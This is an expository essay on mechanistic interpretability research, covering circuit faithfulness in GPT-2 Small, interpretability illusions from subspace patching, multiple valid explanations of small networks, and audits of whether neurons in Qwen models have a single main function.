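Discarding repeated names should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding "Mary was happy" before John's second appearance and, in a harder version, "Mary sat on a bench" as well. They ran the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

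| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model still preferred the right name, though less strongly. The circuit's performance barely declined, and with three mentions it did more than twice as well as the model it was meant to explain.

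The high scores come from the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the published circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". Running the circuit alone cuts every connection outside it. The duplicate-token heads can then signal only the repetition of "John", which reveals the answer. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it strongly favours "John".

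Nainani and colleagues then repeated the search with path patching to find what the full model does. The new circuits used the same 26 heads. They added 10 connections to the original 110 when Mary was mentioned twice, and 20 when she was mentioned three times. These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The choice between the repeated names seems to depend partly on word order. Head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one.

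The heads performed the same functions on the new prompts, but the model did not follow the procedure attributed to the whole circuit. The S-inhibition heads can suppress either repeated name, and the model compares the evidence for each instead of discarding every name that occurs twice.

### How the 87% depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the original circuit's faithfulness on the original task, varying details of the method. The score rose when they cut individual connections instead of removing whole heads. In the version that matches the published account most closely, they also kept the circuit's connections only at the specified words, and the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average lowered the score, and so did ignoring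 word positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

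The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's behaviour well on average, but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the circuit is wrong. Different ablation methods partly measure different things, which they show with tiny transformers that they compiled from programs and so understood completely. In one of these, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but setting it to zero removes the position information, so it seems essential. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three automatic search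 methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

A published circuit is therefore an unreliable standard for judging automated methods, unless they use the same kind of ablation. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may also just be recalling it, with errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of head correctly. But GPT-5 credits the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, and lists head 5.8 as a standard induction head, though Wang and colleagues considered it a weak case.

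### Patching a single direction

The activation of an MLP layer or a whole attention layer is a long vector that can carry several pieces of information. To find one of them, such as which name came first, researchers can patch a single direction in the vector and leave the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training it until patching it makes the model answer as if the names had swapped places.

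Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Imagine a component whose activation has only two numbers. The first depends on which name came first, but no later part of the network reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is always 0. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. If a and b are these two activations and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along v gives

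b + (a · v − b · v) × v

For the diagonal direction, v is (0.71, 0.71). The dot products are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × v, which is (1, 1).

| Copied from A into B | Activation after the patch | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The two prompts differ along the diagonal because their first numbers differ, but the first number is disconnected from the output. The patch changes the output because it also changes the second number, which is dormant. The resulting activation, (0, 1), occurs on neither prompt.

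Makelov and colleagues looked for this in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The MLP layer there has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected. They used DAS on this layer and on the residual stream just after it. The percentages show how much each patch reduced the logit difference, and a figure above 100% means the other name had the higher logit on average.

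| Patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers' queries ignore it. The residual direction passes every check and is close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't affect the output is removed, and patching the whole layer does nothing useful. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have learned to track the order of names, the researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

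They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that edits made with ROME, a method for editing facts, closely resemble patches along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part from these patches eliminated almost all of their effect. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them, since an edit can activate a dormant route in almost any MLP layer.

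### Illusions or facts about the network?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a patch that works along a partly disconnected direction reveals a fact about how the network represents things, and that a good method should be able to find it.

Their main argument uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, yet its direction has a disconnected part, because adding 2 to the third number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues removed this part and found that patching the rest had only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the direction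 that carries the signal.

The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along vectors of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. For example, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gives an output of 5. But the direction they consider illusory in this toy network also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the good direction. The test can't identify the right direction in the toy network either way, so Wu and colleagues are right that it doesn't define an illusion. However, the toy network has only one output, and in GPT-2 the same test clearly separated the two directions.

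Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A reduction in the logit difference can indeed exaggerate an effect. If the model gives one of two names a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference has halved but the model still chooses the same name. But counting changed answers can miss contributions when several components contribute to the same behavior. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching a direction in any single head of layer 8 changed no answers, although leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 weakened a patch of the whole layer the most. Judged only by changed answers, the S-inhibition heads in layer 8 would have no function individually.

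Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces a particular answer. This criticism doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which did not use DAS.

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Both find the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction changes 70–75% of answers, and both find almost no sign of it in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. A component's main function is what it does on real inputs, and the dormant direction hardly varies on those, although Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals something the network can do. The distinction between what the network can do and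 what it normally does is less secure in the toy network. There, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the three coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, so both descriptions fit the same behaviour.

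## Small networks in which several explanations fit

The question of what a component mainly does may not always have a single answer if two descriptions often fit the same behaviour, as in the toy network that Makelov's and Wu's groups argued about. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check completely in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

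### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They searched for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on large models.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers tested every possible part of a small network by deleting the rest, and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, to describe each neuron in a circuit, accepting any gate that matched the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations that assigned a gate to every neuron, an average of about 536 per circuit.

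The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. If an algorithm first computes whether both inputs are 1, for example, the researchers patch the neurons that might hold this result and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found places for both in the network, 159 in total, that passed every such test.

Many of these explanations differ less than the numbers suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network. The circuit has neurons P and Q in the first hidden layer and R and S in the second. In some of the readings, the neurons compute the following:

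| Inputs | P: "not both" | Q: "neither" | R: "P implies Q" | S: "P but not Q" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R and S always take opposite values, so the output neuron could be computing "not R", "S", "S but not R" or "R implies S". These appear in the list as four readings. They give different outputs only when R and S are equal, which never happens on real inputs. A researcher could separate them by forcing R and S to the same value, but that would test what the output neuron can do rather than what it normally does.

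The readings also differ on what P and Q compute. In half of them, P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", and in the other half the labels are swapped. Each neuron's activation moves in one direction as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to two, so its label depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1. The description "it tracks how many inputs are 1" would cover both labels.

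Patching was a much stricter test in this network. Its 59 circuits have 114,230 readings, but only four of the 56 XOR formulas tested passed patching, in a total of 12 placements. All four formulas amount to "at least one input is 1, but not both". In all 12 placements, the same neuron registers whether both inputs are 1, while either of two others can register whether at least one is. So several explanations fit the network, but they all give the first neuron the same function, at least among the formulas tested.

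The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. This may be because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. If so, the problem is less severe in language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, than in these toy networks.

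Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some produce nearly the same output vector, and the small difference doesn't change the model's preferred answer if that answer has a clear lead. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

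Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about only the first step, the model preferred the intermediate answer, "France", in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. However, activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so the two subsets may work differently. One might supply "France" while the other mainly disrupts "Paris".

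### Transformers that match brackets

An obvious way for a transformer to close nested brackets correctly is to have a head attend to the last bracket still open. If that bracket is "[", the next closing bracket must be "]". Researchers had found heads that do this in some trained models, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer doesn't need such a head. Myopic methods are those that inspect one part of a model at a time.

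They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type of each bracket and how deeply it is nested. They proved that, under minor conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer. To see why, let v be the vector that the second layer's attention collects from a string, and s what one extra matched pair adds to it. If someone inserts the pair n times, the model normalises the result, and the rest of the network receives

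(v + n × s) ÷ (length of v + n × s)

Suppose v is (0, 5) when the last open bracket is round and (0, −5) when it is square, and s is (1, 0). With no extra pairs, the normalised vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are easy to tell apart. With 100 extra pairs, they are about (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05). The difference disappears as n grows, but the two strings still need different closing brackets, so s must be zero.

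This condition allows the head to attend in many different ways, even equally to every bracket. If each closing bracket adds the opposite of what its opening bracket added, the matched pairs cancel, only the unclosed brackets remain, and the MLP can compute which of them came last. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be equal across brackets were more than 99% accurate. Someone who looked only at the head's attention would learn nothing about brackets.

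Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues show that setting some of the weights in a large random transformer to zero can almost always make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. Many of the layers only have to pass their input along, and we can choose which ones. So for any weight matrix in the large network, there are two ways of pruning that result in the same matrix but produce networks with different functions.

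Both proofs concern what is possible, so ordinary training might still tend to produce the obvious solution. To check, the researchers trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most didn't attend to the last open bracket, and their attention varied with the random starting weights. Their attention patterns differed by about 2.2, on a measure where random patterns differ by 2.85 on average. Restricting the first layer as in the proof, with one particular encoding of bracket type and depth, reduced this to 0.24, so the architecture can remove much of the variation.

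Wen and colleagues trained some models to copy a string of brackets unchanged. This task doesn't involve matching brackets, and the residual stream can carry each token to the output without any attention. The models still had neat attention patterns, which misleadingly suggested that the heads help to match brackets. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. In a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer seemed to pick out a particular type of bracket and another the closing brackets.

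Wen and colleagues don't claim that studying a whole circuit would fail. Their bracket models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and adding a training term that rewarded cancellation improved performance on these strings. Testing on longer strings can therefore expose differences between models that look equivalent on short ones.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (10 + 3 = 1). They used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks place the numbers around a circle, so each corresponds to an angle.

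The clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the result. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) equals cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y, and attention can multiply. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, as if the circle were cut into slices. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The following example uses an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1.

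| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 390°, the same as 30° | At 15°, 0.26 from the centre |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 210° and 180° | 390°, the same as 30° | At 195°, 0.97 from the centre |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 240° | At the centre |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | 300° | At the centre |

The midpoints at 15° and 195° lie on the same line, and doubling either angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. But the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, because the midpoint is at the centre for both pairs.

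This weakness makes it possible to tell which algorithm a network uses. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. When c is the right answer, the clock's logit is always 1, while the pizza's depends on the gap between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a transformer with constant attention, but not in an ordinary one. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%.

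The pizza network compensates for its blind spot by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. It was right 33% of the time with one circle, 91% with three, and 100% with six. As with the name movers in GPT-2 Small, removing one circle would therefore give a poor idea of what it does when the others are present.

Small changes in design determine which algorithm a network learns. As the researchers gradually changed constant attention to ordinary attention, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched later in that progression. Some networks may use a mixture of the two. Neither algorithm explains most of the networks, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of the deeper ones did.

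The clock and the pizza correctly describe different networks, and tests can distinguish them, whereas the readings of XOR are rival explanations of one network. The two algorithms show that researchers can't infer a network's algorithm from its task, or from what they found in a similar network.

### Choosing between explanations

Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected for needing one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in stricter causal tests, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out.

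Uniqueness may also matter less if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which take different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. But explanations that agree on every normal input can disagree about an edited network. The four readings of the XOR output neuron would make different predictions if an edit made R and S equal.

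Several explanations can also be true at different levels of abstraction. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the clusters together pick out one. So a pizza network can also be an example of this more abstract algorithm. This doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same goal and way of simplifying the network.

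Another possibility is that neurons and heads are the wrong units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were similar even for unrelated tasks, largely because they contained the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied between inputs for the same task.

Parameter decomposition is a search for better units in the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One of these pieces can extend across several heads or neurons. Training adjusts the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible for any given token. The model's output should stay the same whichever of the unneeded pieces the researchers remove,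 fully or partly, and training includes a search for the combination that changes the output most. This test is stricter than deleting everything outside a circuit at once. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method counts both as needed.

The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed 205 at an average position. Attention to the previous token, which researchers usually attribute to a single head, depended on a pair of pieces that spans several heads. For "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the full model. But when the search could choose which of the other pieces to remove, the probability fell below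 0.0005. With a set of 150 pieces, the probability in the same test was 0.44. The six pieces are therefore a working circuit but far from a full account of how the model chooses the word. The method also has limits. At least one of the six pieces responds to apparently unrelated things, and a longer search finds removals that ruin the model's output. Five months later, Goodfire published its argument that neurons are good units after all.

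## Neurons of Qwen models: do nine in ten have one main job?

"Neural Networks Are Already Clean" takes its main figure for language models from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying too heavily on the numbers.

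Earlier figures were far lower. OpenAI's 2023 project counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as well explained. In the same year, a rater for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons from a small one-layer model. The median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change. But the studies also used different standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

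Saying that nine in ten neurons have one main job would also overstate the result, because the 90% is a share of poles, and each neuron has two. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. A neuron with one main job at each pole may still do two different things, like the Llama neuron that responds to the Pacific Northwest at one pole and to "east coast" at the other. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, though, because they have opposite effects on the residual stream.

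In BERT, random directions produced readable themes as often as neurons did, so a high score may partly reflect how readily a judge sees a theme. It would help to know how the same audit rates random directions. The companion study by Tigges and colleagues uses them as a baseline in its analysis of what neurons compute.

### Where one job ends

Cammarata explains in a note that the 90% figure can change when an auditor includes weaker activations, because these occur on more loosely related things. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era.

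Invented figures for a neuron like the Titanic one show how the cut-off and the definition of "one thing" work together.

| Firings counted | Number | About the Titanic | About the Titanic, other voyages or machines of the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 10 | 200 | 95% | 99% |
| Activation above 5 | 1,000 | 75% | 96% |
| Activation above 1 | 7,000 | 28% | 90% |

Suppose we say a neuron has one main job if a single description fits at least 80% of its firings. The description "the Titanic" then meets this standard only at the highest cut-off. The broader description meets it at all three cut-offs, but is much less useful for predicting when the neuron will fire.

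Auditors also have to choose how to set the cut-off. Many use a percentile, such as the top 3% of a neuron's activations over all tokens. If a neuron fires on only 0.1% of tokens, that top 3% includes 29 tokens on which it is nearly silent for every one on which it fires. If a neuron fires on 20% of tokens, the top 3% leaves out 85% of its firings. Auditors can instead count every activation above some fraction of the strongest one, but then a single extreme value can shift the cut-off. Cammarata is somewhat against standardising the rule across neurons and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range and sparsity. That may suit the neurons better, but it makes the total harder for others to reproduce.

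Some errors make neurons seem to have more unrelated jobs than they do. Cammarata's tool reported several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool had looked only at the preceding text, so it missed what the neuron was predicting. Cammarata says that jobs that seem unrelated almost always turn out to be related on closer study.

In the sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were "non-arbitrary mixtures" when judged by their strong activations. The samples were small, and being a non-arbitrary mixture is a weaker property than having one main job. A neuron with three related jobs of equal size is a non-arbitrary mixture, but no single job accounts for most of its effect. Cammarata doesn't think much in interpretability depends on the exact count, and cares more about why things share a neuron. That is the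 right priority for asking whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but it doesn't settle how many neurons have a main function.

inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. Its result will be easiest to interpret if the researchers fix the cut-off and the breadth of "one job" before they look at the neurons.

### From the audit to the companion study

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The companion study, which Goodfire published in November 2026, concentrates on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, an MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one more, the shared expert, is always on. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

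Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have been poor units. They might rarely play an identifiable role, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or they might be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire. To test for these problems, they first removed weak activations to see whether the model needed them. They then traced the circuits around individual firings and grouped these circuits by role. Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways.

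### What the model loses without its weak activations

For each token in each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This result supports the decision to describe only strong firings, since the weak ones together contribute little to predictions on average. But an average can hide damage to particular abilities. One section of the study covers restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These are presumably cases where the gate and the input are both negative. Swish turns the negative gate value into a small negative number, and multiplying that by the negative input gives a weak positive activation. For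 example, a gate value of −1 and an input value of −2 give an activation of about 0.5. A description of only the strong firings would omit these contributions.

The 92.2% also excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, counting the shared expert. (That fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including the shared expert's, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. So the model is sparse by either count, but less so than the 92.2% suggests.

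All the sparsity figures in the companion study come from this one model. inneratom-ai therefore ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them are dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons for every token. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

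| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs about 20 times as many neurons per token. In the other families, the number of neurons needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

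The post's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, claims more than this evidence can support. The number of neurons a model uses at once doesn't show how many jobs each one has. A model could use 286,000 neurons for one token even if each had a single role. But the rising number does make it less likely that readable neurons will make a large model's predictions easy to follow. If a person took ten seconds to read each neuron's description, reading all 286,000 for that one token would take 33 days nonstop. Researchers can shorten the list by tracing only the neurons that matter to a particular answer, as Arora and colleagues do, and agents read faster than people, but the descriptions still have to be combined into an explanation.

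inneratom-ai also asked why neurons inside experts look unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. They look this way only on the tokens that the router sends them. Imagine an expert that receives mostly computer code. A neuron in it may seem devoted to semicolons simply because it hardly ever sees French or poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items together. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting.

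This criticism has a limited scope. It can't explain the 90% figure, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. And if the router never sends French to an expert, that expert's neurons have no function on French in normal use. Their narrow main function is real, but it is partly due to the router, and a change in the routing could reveal responses that nobody has described.

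### Modes and the Colorado neuron

To find out what a neuron does when it fires, Tigges and colleagues trace the circuit around each firing, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They group firings with similar circuits and call each group a mode.

One of their examples is a neuron once labeled a "comma neuron" that turned out to be mainly about Colorado. Such a mistake could arise from place names like "Boulder, Colorado", where the model has to predict the state at the comma. A neuron that helps predict "Colorado" would be most active on the comma, so someone who looked only at the tokens where it fires would see a list of commas. The circuit would show that the neuron's firing depends on the city before the comma and promotes the state after it, as with the Titanic neuron and "boat".

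The neuron also has a rare second mode, for tornadoes, so it deals mainly but not exclusively with Colorado. In an archive of storm warnings, the tornado mode might account for most of its effect. How the two modes came to share a neuron is an interesting test for recursive generalization. The link could plausibly be spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", or meaning, since Colorado has tornadoes. Copies of the model saved during training might show which mode came first and whether the neuron had an intermediate function between the two.

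Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons have a single or dominant mode is better evidence for a main function than the audit's themes, because it reflects what the neuron's output does. Researchers can measure and cut the connections in these circuits, but they still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. A strict threshold could separate "Boulder, Colorado" from "the Colorado River", because different words drive the neuron in each, while a loose one could merge Colorado with tornadoes.

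### Testing the descriptions

The agents describe neurons in ordinary language, and a judge model given a description can tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Guessing would score 50% if the test contains equal numbers of each. Using random text makes the test fairly easy. A judge could do well with the description "American states" even if the neuron responds only to Colorado, because most random passages mention no American state. Including passages about Utah and Wyoming would reveal the mistake. OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL had the same weakness, as the "2001" label showed.

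The 95% accuracy would also mean less in normal use, where strong firings are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of passages of either kind, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also 4,995 where it doesn't. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The real judge would do much better than this if it made most of its errors on passages where the neuron fires, but the overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

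Simulation is a harder test, because the simulated activations replace the real ones and the score measures the effect on the model's predictions. The score is

(loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) ÷ largest restorable part of the damage

The average was 73% for strong activations, measured against the loss that could be restored rather than the total loss from ablation. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be restored, a simulation that restores 0.0058 scores 73%, although it repairs only 58% of the total damage. Even so, a short description that recovers nearly three quarters of what it could must contain much of what matters about the neuron's strong firings. The missing quarter could come from a second mode, an imprecise description or errors in the simulated firing strength, and each would bear differently on whether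 the neuron has a main function.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that causes the neurons to fire, since such text would be hard to write from a vague description. But like the synthetic images of whiskers that excited the cat-and-car neuron, such text is weak evidence about a neuron's ordinary firings, so this result is most useful alongside the simulation score.

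Tigges and colleagues report that stronger firings generally matter more to the model and are easier to describe. Their evidence that most neurons have a main function is therefore good for strong firings in one model, on the kinds of text they used.

### Text that ordinary collections leave out

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a mostly appreciative response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) is mainly concerned about the choice of text. People reverse engineer language models partly to explain or predict unexpected harmful behaviour, which often appears in unusual situations. A description that works on familiar text may fail there. testingthewaters proposes the standard that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt.

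It also lists kinds of text that could test the neuron descriptions. These include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), strings of random words, "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" (which make some models behave strangely), and the system prompts and written principles that developers give special weight in training. For in-context learning, a researcher could invent random rules for how an environment changes, so that the model can't rely on what it learned from ordinary documents, then show it a series of observations and ask it to predict the next one.

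Average loss barely reflects such cases. If jailbreaks made up one passage in 10,000 and removing weak activations doubled the loss on all of them, overall loss would rise by only about 0.01%, compared with the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues measured. A neuron could barely activate on web pages yet be essential to how the model handles a jailbreak. Its description would correctly give its main function on web pages but wouldn't help with jailbreaks, where someone concerned with safety most needs it.

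However, Goodfire's method can detect functions that account for little of a neuron's activity, as it did with the rare tornado mode. Running it on the proposed texts would show how many neurons have additional modes there. If most of the firings still fit the existing descriptions, the claim about main functions would hold over a much wider range of inputs.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a good basic unit to explain the model's internal activity accurately and to remain stable across texts. The paper argues that neither neurons nor the features researchers usually learn from activations fully meet both requirements, and it constructs units in Gemma and Llama models that do better. This contradicts the strongest reading of Goodfire's argument, that neurons are all the units researchers need. It is compatible with the claim that most neurons have a main function, since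 a neuron can have one and still be less stable than the best alternative.

### Different meanings at different strengths

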